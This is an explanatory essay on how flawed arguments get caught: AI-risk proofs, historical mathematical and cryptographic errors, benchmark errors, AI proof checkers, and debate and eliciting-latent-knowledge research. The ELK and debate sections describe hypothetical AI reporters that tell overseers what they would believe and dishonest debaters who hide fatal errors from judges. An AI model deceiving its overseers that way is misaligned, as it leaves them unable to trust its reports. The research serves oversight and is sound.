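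The dispute over coherence arguments is unresolved. Wentworth and Lorell, who proposed the resampling theorem, have since posted *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. On LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page, Yudkowsky's essay defending the argument and Thornley's post against it each have a reader score of 158. Thornley objects both to how the argument is stated, because writers meant different things by "coherence theorem", and to its assumption of completeness, which many of them had not mentioned.

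### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues posted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* as a preprint in 2019 and presented it in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference. The paper, whose proof remains valid, concerns a simplified agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

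In a small example, an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the rewards of the four final states are random and independent, each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of the possible reward assignments. The theorem is much more general. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

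The paper's appendix shows that this claim is not a tautology, though it may look like one. The paper defines a state's POWER as roughly the reward an optimal agent could expect from that state, averaged over many reward functions. The appendix gives an example in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, showing that the move to the state with more POWER need not be more likely to be optimal.

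This can happen on a road map with five towns. The north road leads to a junction with access to three of the towns, and the north-east road to a junction with access to the other two. If each town's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three towns is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3, so the northern junction has more POWER. But suppose two of the three northern towns also have shorter, direct roads from the starting point. A traveller who dislikes delay would then take the north road only if the third town were the best of the five, which happens one time in five, while the north-east road is best two times in five.

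The philosopher Thorstad and Turner himself have both criticised the conclusions people drew from Turner's theorem on power-seeking. The theorem describes optimal policies, but training a real AI system produces a policy that may be far from optimal for any simple reward. The theorem is also about most reward functions, and no developer would ever choose most of them, so it doesn't show that most of the AI systems companies will build would seek power. Keeping options open in a diagram of states is also very different from taking control of a government or a data centre.

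The theorem still has some value for the argument about AI risk. In its setting, a machine doesn't need a human-like ambition to want power, as sceptics sometimes claim, because keeping options open is useful for many unrelated goals. But a reader can accept the whole proof and still think a trained system is unlikely to seek power. The fault is in the link to real systems, so the NeurIPS referees could not have caught it by checking the mathematics.

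### The containment proof

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016 preprint) bases the conclusion in its title on computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve at all. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A standard construction extends the result to harm. A perfect checker would determine, for any program, whether running it would ever cause harm. For any program P that is harmless in itself, one can write a new program that runs P and, if P ever stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when P stops, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, and therefore no perfect checker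 exists.

Turing's theorem rules out only a checker that is always right about every program. It doesn't prevent engineers from finding the answer for one program and one input. For example, they can show that a program that adds two numbers and prints the total will stop. They can also restrict a system's design so that it is easy to analyse, or use a cautious checker that rejects every program it can't verify, though such a checker would reject some safe programs.

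Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by assuming that a superintelligence would contain a program that includes all the programs a universal computer can run. Under that assumption, strict containment requires simulating something that nobody can simulate in general. The assumption has some basis, because many current AI systems write and run code, and predicting what such a system will do with every possible request is as hard as predicting what every program will do.

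Even so, containing a system doesn't always require predicting it. An operating system can stop any program after ten seconds without knowing whether it would have stopped by itself. Whether a superintelligence could evade a limit like that depends on security, persuasion and hardware, and the halting problem does not answer it. So the proof may be flawless while the paper's title claims more than the proof supports. The objection is to the paper's claim and to applying a theorem about all programs to the one system that somebody builds.

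### How long the faults lasted

| Argument | Readers before the criticism | How long it stood | Where the fault lies | Conceded or contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 timelines model | Hundreds of invited reviewers, then about a million visitors | Under three months | Mostly the statement, assumptions and steps | Graph, one argument and several unclear explanations conceded; growth curve contested |
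| Coherence argument | Researchers on forums and readers of papers | About fifteen years | Statement and the assumption of completeness | Contested |
| Power-seeking theorem | Conference referees | Proof still stands | Link to trained AI systems | Turner himself has criticised the conclusions drawn |
| Containment proof | Journal referees | Proof still stands | Statement and link to a single designed system | Proof unaffected; the objection is to the conclusion |

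The AI 2027 model, which had the most detailed code, was thoroughly refuted soonest, and the coherence argument, which was stated most vaguely, lasted longest. This is probably because precise claims are easier to check. A critic could run the AI 2027 program with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and see an absurd result. Thornley had to work out what the coherence theorems were supposed to be before he could criticise them. Authors who publish their code therefore suffer more embarrassment than authors who write vaguely, and the public may wrongly conclude that their work is worse.

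Expertise in AI also mattered less than one might expect. titotal claims no expertise in AI, and Thornley is a philosopher. titotal ran the code and Thornley asked for the exact theorem, steps that earlier readers had either not taken or not written up. For the other two papers, a critic only needs to compare the conclusion with what the proof assumes. Referees may struggle to do this because much of the overstatement happens after publication, when other people cite the paper.

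Like the resampling theorem, these four cases don't give an error rate, because they became known only when somebody found a fault. Four faulted arguments would be a much worse record out of ten prominent ones than out of four hundred, and nobody has counted the arguments that critics attacked without success.

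## Errors that survived review in mathematics, cryptography and machine learning

Older fields have longer records of their mistakes than AI safety does. Those records show how long an error can last in reviewed work and who eventually finds it.

### A proof that stood for eleven years

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Other mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890.

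Kempe started from the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. His method was to set that region aside, colour the rest with four colours, and put it back. If its neighbours use at most three colours, the region can take a fourth. If they use all four, some of the map must be recoloured to free a colour for it.

The proof is correct for a region with four neighbours coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Starting from the red neighbour, the proof follows every chain of adjoining red and blue regions. If no chain reaches the blue neighbour, exchanging red and blue along the chains turns the red neighbour blue and frees red. If a chain does reach the blue neighbour, it separates the green and yellow neighbours, so exchanging green and yellow on the green neighbour's side frees green.

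With five neighbours, two share a colour, and in the hardest case Kempe made two exchanges, one for each of that pair. A wall makes each exchange safe by itself. But the two walls can cross, and the first exchange may then recolour part of the second wall, so the second exchange no longer frees the colour. Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens. As with the resampling theorem, each step was harmless alone and the error came from combining them, which is hard to notice when checking a proof line by line.

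Heawood's map refuted Kempe's proof but not the four-colour theorem. Heawood saved enough of Kempe's method to show that five colours are always enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 by having a computer work through a huge number of cases. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, recalls that their proof started a long debate about whether a proof that nobody can survey counts as a proof.

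The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales's proof of it relied on long computer calculations, and the referees stopped short of saying they were certain it was correct. Their verdict was more informative than most endorsements because it included their doubt. Hales responded by organising a formal check of the whole proof with proof assistants, which succeeded. Vladimir Voevodsky, one of the leading geometers of his generation, also turned to proof assistants because of errors in his own published work.

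### Security proofs and working attacks

A security proof in cryptography usually shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe to be very hard, such as reversing the RSA encryption function without the key. If the proof is correct, breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving that problem.

OAEP is a way of scrambling a message before encrypting it with a function like RSA. Its designers published a security proof in 1994. The proof was meant to show that OAEP is secure with any function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse without a key, even if an attacker can submit altered messages and learn how the receiver decrypts them. Seven years later, in 2001, Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof and showed that the same kind of reasoning could not establish the general claim. Cryptographers soon proved in a different way that OAEP is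 secure with RSA, the function people used with it, so the scheme in use had been secure even though the original proof was invalid.

OCB2 is a method of encrypting data that also lets the receiver detect tampering. It had a security proof and was part of an international standard when cryptographers published attacks on it in 2018 and 2019. The attacks allowed an outsider to forge messages that the receiver would accept as genuine, which the proof was supposed to rule out.

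An attack on a cryptographic scheme is far more persuasive than an objection to its proof. Reviewers can argue for months about whether a gap in a proof matters, but anyone can run an attack and see whether the forged message is accepted. This also gives cryptographers an incentive to look for errors, since breaking a standard makes their reputation. Mathematicians have no such incentive to look for flawed theorems in obscure areas of their field.

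### A popular algorithm with a false theorem

In 2015, a leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper that introduced Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks. The paper included a proof that Adam converges, which roughly means that in well-behaved problems its average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters. In 2018, other researchers refuted the theorem with a counterexample.

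The problem comes from how Adam chooses its step size. It divides the slope by the square root of a running average of recent squared slopes, which evens out the steps but also shrinks the effect of a rare, large slope.

If the slopes for a single parameter repeat in the cycle 4, −1, −1, they add up to 2, so the parameter should go down. A simple version of Adam that doesn't smooth the slopes themselves and gives the newest squared slope 90% of the weight in the running average moves it up instead. Once the updates settle into a repeating pattern, the large slope moves the parameter down by 1.05 units and the two small ones move it up by 0.65 and 0.94, a net rise of 0.54 units every three steps. The parameter keeps rising for as long as the slopes repeat this way.

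This particular pattern does no harm with a longer memory, but for any fixed length of memory, a rarer and larger slope causes the same problem. If the newest squared slope has weight w, a single step can never exceed 1/√w units, however large the slope. For a common setting, w = 0.001, the limit is about 32 units. Suppose one slope in every 20,000 is 20,000 and all the others are −1. Their sum is positive, so the parameter should go down. But the large slope moves it down by at most 32 units, and the small ones move it up by several thousand.

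Adam was one of the most popular algorithms in the field throughout those three years, yet heavy use did not expose the error quickly. Its users cared about whether their networks trained well, which they usually did, and had no reason to look at the proof. Use tests a theorem only when somebody applies the theorem itself or tries to improve on it. Most practitioners kept using Adam after 2018 because they still cared about training results rather than the proof.

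An adversarial image is a picture with changes too small for a person to notice that cause an AI system to misclassify it. Athalye and colleagues in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, defeated defences against such images that conferences had already accepted. Papers that propose a defence normally report the researchers' own attempts to defeat it. A referee may find nothing wrong with the description of those tests, but it is very difficult to tell from a description how hard the researchers tried to break their own work. Claims that an AI system withstood its developer's safety tests have the same weakness.

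### A benchmark with errors in 42% of its problems

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred unpublished problems that test how well AI models do mathematics. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and other experts reviewed each one for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, commissioned second reviews of a random sample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and it conservatively assumed an error rate of 10% when estimating how many problems were beyond current models.

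Those estimates were much too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. The June update addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. There are 338 left, so the original set must have had about 350.

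If the errors were equally common in the sample that experts reviewed twice, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight, well below the BMJ reviewers' 30%. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI may have applied a stricter standard in 2026 than the second reviewers did, and the collection changed in between. But no plausible adjustment for these differences would explain the whole gap between 5% and 42%.

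The low rate is partly explained by how long checking takes. To check an answer independently, a reviewer has to solve the problem, and Epoch AI says that a typical one takes a researcher in that branch of mathematics several hours and the hardest take days. Few reviewers will do this for somebody else's problem. An AI system can attempt all 350, and a person then needs to check only the problems where its answer differs from the official one. The problems were also unpublished, to prevent models from training on them, so no outside reader could have noticed a wrong answer by accident.

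### Audits of recent proofs

Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, examined a proof in mathematical analysis that depends on exact computer calculations. The proof appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Communications in Mathematical Physics*, a peer-reviewed journal, in 2025. Zheng found 11 defects that affect the proof, none of which the journal version had corrected, and gave exact counterexamples to several of the bounds in the proof's code.

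Zheng concludes that the published calculations do not prove the result, although the intended theorem may still be true and the reasoning that reduces it to a calculation is unaffected. For the audit, Zheng used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to compare formulas with code and write exact checks. Zheng is also preparing a simpler proof of the same result, and so had more reason than a referee to go through the old one. Zheng knows of no earlier published independent audit at this level of detail that found several such defects in a computer-assisted proof in analysis, probably because few people had tried.

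OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts went through this process much faster. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts, all written by an internal AI model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours. These were the manuscripts with the sign error. The company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

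Accounts differ about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit discovered the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, attributes the discovery to experts. Both could be true if the experts worked for OpenAI or if several people noticed the error independently. The answer bears on whether OpenAI's own checking works, and the company could settle the question by publishing the audit.

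The speed of the corrections is only partly reassuring. No referee had accepted the manuscripts, and OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. Hundreds of mathematicians had a strong interest in reading them that week, which is more attention than almost any journal article gets. Even so, 722 manuscripts are too many for anyone to read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without a machine-checked proof.

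Liu describes another group of OpenAI papers, eleven preprints that each claimed progress on a major problem. An AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision. Liu works with the checker's developers and used it on his own paper, so he has an interest in its reputation, and he doesn't say how anyone chose the eleven. But the finding is striking, because OpenAI presumably took more care with these results than with most.

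OSVerify checks proofs with two agents. One breaks a proof into small pieces and proposes possible errors. The other decides separately whether each one is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial. Liu and two colleagues used it on their AI-assisted proof of a conjecture about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory. Three of the strongest AI systems available had already checked an early draft in twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify found one that affected three places, although it ran on an older model than one of those three systems.

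Those twelve clean reports were very weak evidence of correctness, which fits Kohli's finding that AI judges make the same mistakes. The difference probably came more from the instructions and the effort spent on each step than from the model's intelligence.

The developers also tested OSVerify with deliberately weak models, on 94 solutions to research-level problems, of which 59 were wrong. They allowed each method to reject no more than 5% of the correct solutions. A majority vote of 16 ordinary AI judgements caught 35.9% of the wrong solutions, and OSVerify caught 58.0%. If each method rejected the full 5% of correct solutions, a pass from the majority vote would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 and a pass from OSVerify about 2.3. Both methods are much better than no check, but a pass from either would not raise a 50% belief that a solution is correct above 70%.

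### An error that was not there

One of the best-publicised alleged flaws in an AI-written proof was a false alarm. In August 2026, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki reported a reversed condition in a lemma from *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of results that OpenAI obtained with an internal model. They withdrew the claim in a revised version dated 25 August. *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains what happened.

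The lemma concerns a game that two players play many times at once. A procedure picks rounds one by one, and should continue only while the players' average chance of losing a remaining round, given that they won the rounds already picked, is above some threshold. The manuscript marks losing with a bar over a symbol, but the Sienickis worked from text extracted from the PDF, and the extraction software had dropped the bar. In their copy, the procedure continued while the average chance of winning was above the threshold, which makes no sense.

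They backed up the objection with a counterexample in which the players have a 95% chance of winning both of two rounds and otherwise lose both. With a threshold of 10%, the procedure in their copy would continue, because 95% is more than 10%. It would then look for a round with more than a 10% chance of losing, but each round has only a 5% chance. This reasoning is correct, but it refutes only the damaged copy.

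After the correction, they rebuilt the lemma from the beginning and found it sound. They also checked selected parts of the remaining argument and found no confirmed error. An accompanying Lean proof of the main theorem was already public, which was evidence that the theorem was correct but did not guarantee that every sentence of the written proof was right.

The counterexample would have convinced most readers who did not check the original page. Gillen and Harwood made the opposite mistake with the resampling theorem when they took a real counterexample for a computer error. Anyone counting errors in published proofs also has to check the claims of error, because some will be wrong.

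### Why certain errors come to light

Kempe's proof stood for eleven years, the OAEP proof for seven and the Adam proof for three. The people who found the faults all had a particular interest in the argument, and few were routine readers. Heawood was working on map colouring, Shoup was studying what the OAEP proof established, and the theorists who refuted Adam's theorem wanted an algorithm with a valid guarantee. Zheng wanted a simpler proof, and Gillen and Harwood wanted a smaller constant.

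Counterexamples ended most of the disputes. Heawood had a map on which Kempe's method failed, the critics of OCB2 had forged messages that the scheme accepted as genuine, and the critics of Adam had a sequence of gradients on which it failed to converge to the optimum.

Until recently, people spent weeks looking for flaws in a result only if they cared a great deal about it. AI checkers have made careful reading much easier, and a systematic search of every problem, including ones nobody had reason to doubt, uncovered the FrontierMath errors. Such a search gives a better idea of how common errors are than a list of famous mistakes, because it doesn't depend on which problems attracted a rival's scrutiny, though it can still miss errors.

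### The reply that most theorems have held

Mathematicians can reasonably answer that their system works. They have built on accepted theorems for centuries, and a false theorem that many people use should eventually produce a contradiction. Faulty proofs also often have true conclusions. The four-colour theorem, the security of OAEP with RSA and the main results of the eleven OpenAI preprints all survived errors in their proofs. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), 7 of 50 papers from one of the field's top journals omitted an assumption that the theorem needed to be true, but most of the missing assumptions were trivial.

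This is a good reason to trust established mathematics, but it applies less to other fields. Mathematicians usually have strong grounds for believing a conjecture before anybody proves it. Nobody had found a map that needed five colours, so the four colour theorem was probably true whether or not Kempe's proof was correct. In Bayesian terms, the prior is high, and a flawed proof does little harm because it was never the main reason for the belief.

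For a new encryption method, the proof is much of the reason to believe it is secure. When the proof of OCB2 failed, the method turned out to be insecure too. Arguments that a new kind of AI system is safe are closer to this case than to the four-colour theorem, because there is little experience to rely on if an argument fails, and some people may want to make the system misbehave.

The reply is also strongest for theorems that many others depend on. Most theorems have few readers after publication and few results that build on them. If one of these is false, a contradiction may never appear, and the lack of known errors may only mean that nobody has tested it.

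### Why nobody knows how many errors remain

The number of known errors depends on how many errors exist and how hard people have looked for them, and records of published corrections don't separate the two. A journal may have few corrections because its referees are excellent or because its readers are inattentive.

Recent papers also look more reliable than they are, because there has been less time to find their errors. If a mistake in a proof typically takes eleven years to find, as Kempe's did, then a mistake published in 2020 will typically not be found until 2031. Comparing the known errors in old and new papers would therefore make the field seem to improve even if nothing had changed.

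Bianchi and colleagues made a rare attempt to count errors in machine learning papers, running their checker on work from several leading venues. It reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025. In earlier tests, 83% of the checker's reports were correct and it caught 60% of planted errors. If those rates apply here, the average 2025 paper would have about eight mistakes (5.9 × 0.83 / 0.6), most of them minor.

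That estimate is probably too low, since planted errors are easier to find than the ones authors make. The 83% comes only from papers with at least one potentially serious mistake, so it may not apply to the rest. We also can't tell from a count of wrong signs and mislabelled tables how many papers have a false main claim, which is what matters most to readers.

Ecologists have a method for estimating the size of a population they can't fully observe, which also works for errors. Suppose two reviewers read the same paper independently. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, ten of which the first also found. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's errors, so a reasonable guess is that she caught half of all the errors, which makes 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about five remain.

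The estimate is good only if the two reviewers' chances of catching an error are unrelated. If the paper contains another 40 errors that neither would notice, their results will be the same and the estimate will still be 30. Shared blind spots always make the estimate too low, by an amount the reviewers can't measure from their own results. The second reviews of FrontierMath underestimated the error rate in a similar way, putting it at one in 20, because the experts had the same habits as the original reviewers.

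## Red-teaming and debate: what happens when critics are told to attack

Reviewers with the same habits tend to overlook the same errors, however carefully they read. Asking someone to break an argument changes what they look for and may change what they find. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of aligning AI systems, has published the rules, prizes and verdicts of one such exercise.

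### The builder and the breaker

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. One such plan protects the diamond, but another lets a thief replace it with a fake. If the system predicts the video correctly in the second case, its calculations probably include the information that the diamond is a fake. The problem is how to train it to report this when people ask.

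Christiano and colleagues test possible solutions in a game with two roles. A builder proposes a way to train the "reporter", the part of the system that answers questions. A breaker describes a world in which the training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder may ask for details and argue that the world is inconsistent or that the training would work there. If the argument succeeds, the breaker has to describe another world. Otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal.

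The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, in which people can tell what happened, and hoping that it stays honest in hard ones. The breaker responds by describing a reporter that gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. In the easy cases that answer is also the true one, so training can't distinguish this reporter from an honest one. When a thief fools the camera, this reporter says that the diamond is safe.

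Next, the builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results, since operators know their own tricks. The breaker answers with a reporter that infers as much from the video as the most careful human could. It catches every trick a human operator can devise, but misses one that depends on physics no human understands. The builder then gives people AI assistants to teach them the physics. The breaker replies that training such good teachers might take far more computing power than training the vault's own system, so a company might not pay for them.

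To win, the breaker must describe a possible world in which the reporter understands the question but gives a clearly wrong answer, and the system has the information to know that the answer is wrong. One such world is enough to defeat a proposal, however unlikely it is. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. As a result, the game also rejects ideas that might work well for the AI systems companies actually build.

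### What the prize contest produced

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center opened the game to the public. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the published counterexamples and so forced the breaker to invent a new one. An especially promising proposal could earn $50,000, and entrants could earn more than the minimum by including new counterexamples of their own. If the center posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive that one too.

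In the first round of its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *ELK prize results* reports that the center had received 197 proposals by the end. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It also published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries.

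One family of proposals used the idea that an honest reporter's answers should change smoothly between similar situations. Suppose a thief hides the theft by putting a screen in front of the camera, and repeats this faster each time until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. An honest reporter would give nearly the same answers about the last two attempts, but a reporter that copies human beliefs would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". Trainers could therefore penalise sudden switches. The counterexample is a system that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter for that system would also make sudden switches.

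The center's researchers were surprised by how similar the entries were. Most explored approaches the center had already considered, although several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. The 197 proposals therefore amounted to far fewer independent attempts. The contest is also weak evidence of how well outsiders find flaws, because they mostly proposed solutions and the center did most of the work of finding flaws in them. The center also judged the results, and it admitted that its decisions were fuzzy, that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes it had no time to correct.

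Documented bounties for errors, such as the AI Futures Project's $100 offer and its $500 payment to titotal, are much smaller. Bounties of that size will mostly reward people who would have looked for errors anyway.

### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a contest in which AI systems attack each other's arguments. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements and trying to expose faults in what the other has written. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks a winner, which is rewarded in training. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty becomes the best strategy.

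There is a little evidence that honesty helps a debater. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI models persuaded judges better when they defended positions that matched their beliefs. But the questions were subjective, so the study could not measure whether the judges reached correct answers.

Irving and colleagues also proved, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises, that a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that many of these problems are far too hard for the judge alone.

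A single adviser can help such a judge with some hard problems by supplying a solution that is easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. But there may be no short solution showing whether White can force a win in a chess-like game with a limited number of moves, because the answer depends on every possible reply to every move. With two debaters, the judge can have them play the game, with the one who answered yes as White and the one who answered no as Black. The judge then only has to check that the moves are legal and see who wins. If White can force a win, a perfect player with White will do it. The theorem holds because every question in PSPACE can be translated into a game of this kind.

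Optimal play is a very demanding condition. If the debater with the right answer plays well but not optimally, a better opponent can beat it, and the judge will then accept the wrong answer. The judge also has to recognise the winner without error, which is easy in a board game but much harder in an argument about AI.

### An error nobody can locate

Debate works well when the critic can trace an error to something small enough for the judge to check. Suppose a debater gives a false total for a million numbers. The critic asks for the totals of the two halves, picks a half whose total is wrong, and asks the debater to split that half too. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge can look it up. The critic has to know at every split which half is wrong.

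*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020, also available as audio from BlueDot Narrated) reports on tests of debate with human judges and debaters. Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses in the method. For example, they used cross-examination to stop a dishonest debater from using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning after hearing the objection. But they also found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

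*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, illustrates the problem with prime numbers. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a large number has factors, but it doesn't find them, and nobody knows a fast way to. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime and splits the claim into a thousand parts, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. If the number is the product of two large primes, and the ranges cover every possible value of the smaller one, exactly one part is false. An honest critic can run the test and be confident that a factor exists, but doesn't know which part to attack. A random choice has a one in a thousand chance of being right. If the debater then splits the chosen part into another thousand, the chance falls to one in a million.

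The judge can't simply believe a critic who says that one of the steps must be wrong. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument with equally many steps, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computation, while the honest debater would have to solve an intractable problem to answer it.

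Readers of a long prose argument sometimes find that the conclusion seems wrong even though every paragraph seems fine. Their distrust may be justified, but it doesn't identify an error for the author to correct.

### Two repairs and what they assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. The honest debater writes out a step-by-step procedure that leads to the answer. If the opponent disagrees, the two narrow the dispute to a single step, and the judge checks only that one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) gives an overview of this model and its relation to obfuscated arguments. Lean has verified a proof of one version of the 2023 result, so the main doubt is whether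 real questions meet its assumptions.

The protocol assumes that the honest debater can reach the answer through steps that people could check. It would solve the prime number example, because the honest side could write out the Miller–Rabin test. But AI systems learn much of what they know from training on examples, and they may be right about something without being able to derive it. This is why Christiano and colleagues think debate would not solve their vault problem, even if every other difficulty with it disappeared.

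Prover-estimator debate changes the critic's task. The prover splits a claim into parts, the estimator gives each part a probability of being true, and the prover must show that one of these probabilities is wrong. In the example, the estimator can give each of the thousand parts a probability of 99.9%. If the prover can't find the factor either, it doesn't know which probability to attack. Treated as independent, the probabilities give only a 37% chance that all thousand parts are true. The false claim has then lost most of its support, although nobody has found the error.

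A sound argument with a thousand necessary steps could fail the same way. A dishonest estimator could assign each step a probability of 99.9%, and the prover would struggle to show that such small doubts are unjustified. The guarantee for honest provers therefore assumes stability, meaning that every correct claim has an argument whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. An argument with several independent lines of support might qualify, but a long chain in which every link is essential probably won't. Many safety arguments are such chains, so the protocol would often leave a judge in doubt about sound ones.

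### Experiments with and without the source text

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and no critic replies. The early ones used questions about long reading passages. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make human judges more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a passage that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

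Two studies from 2024 had different results, probably because their judges had different access to information. Khan and colleagues hid the passage from the judge and found that debates between strong AI models helped weaker judges, and that selecting debaters for persuasiveness improved the judges' accuracy further. Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters, on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude from earlier work that some of the gain from debate came from finding evidence, since debaters who can see the passage will quote the parts that matter. A critic who has read a company's confidential test results could help an outside judge in a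 similar way.

At OpenAI in 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that AI-written critiques of computer code helped people find bugs but also included problems that did not exist. In an earlier study of AI-written summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models are better critics but also write text that is harder to criticise. A larger model may therefore be no better than a smaller one at finding flaws in work by a model of its own size.

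### Critics who know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic still helps weak judges who have all the information. One AI model solved 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles and defended its solutions. Another copy of the model said whether it agreed with each solution and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judges by giving equal weight to accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones. They also examined how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had done any checking of its own.

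| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Verdicts checked, no critic | Verdicts checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
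| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In those pairings the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it checks solutions better than the judge does and the judge treats its objections as claims to verify. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, and the most capable models were also the ones that benefited. The Qwen gain in the top row also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt, and was 7.3 points with a simpler one.

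Where critics helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. These critics were not rewarded for objecting and were free to agree, and most of their mistakes were endorsing wrong solutions. Their advantage came mostly from their opening statement. Without the later rounds of rebuttal, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same.

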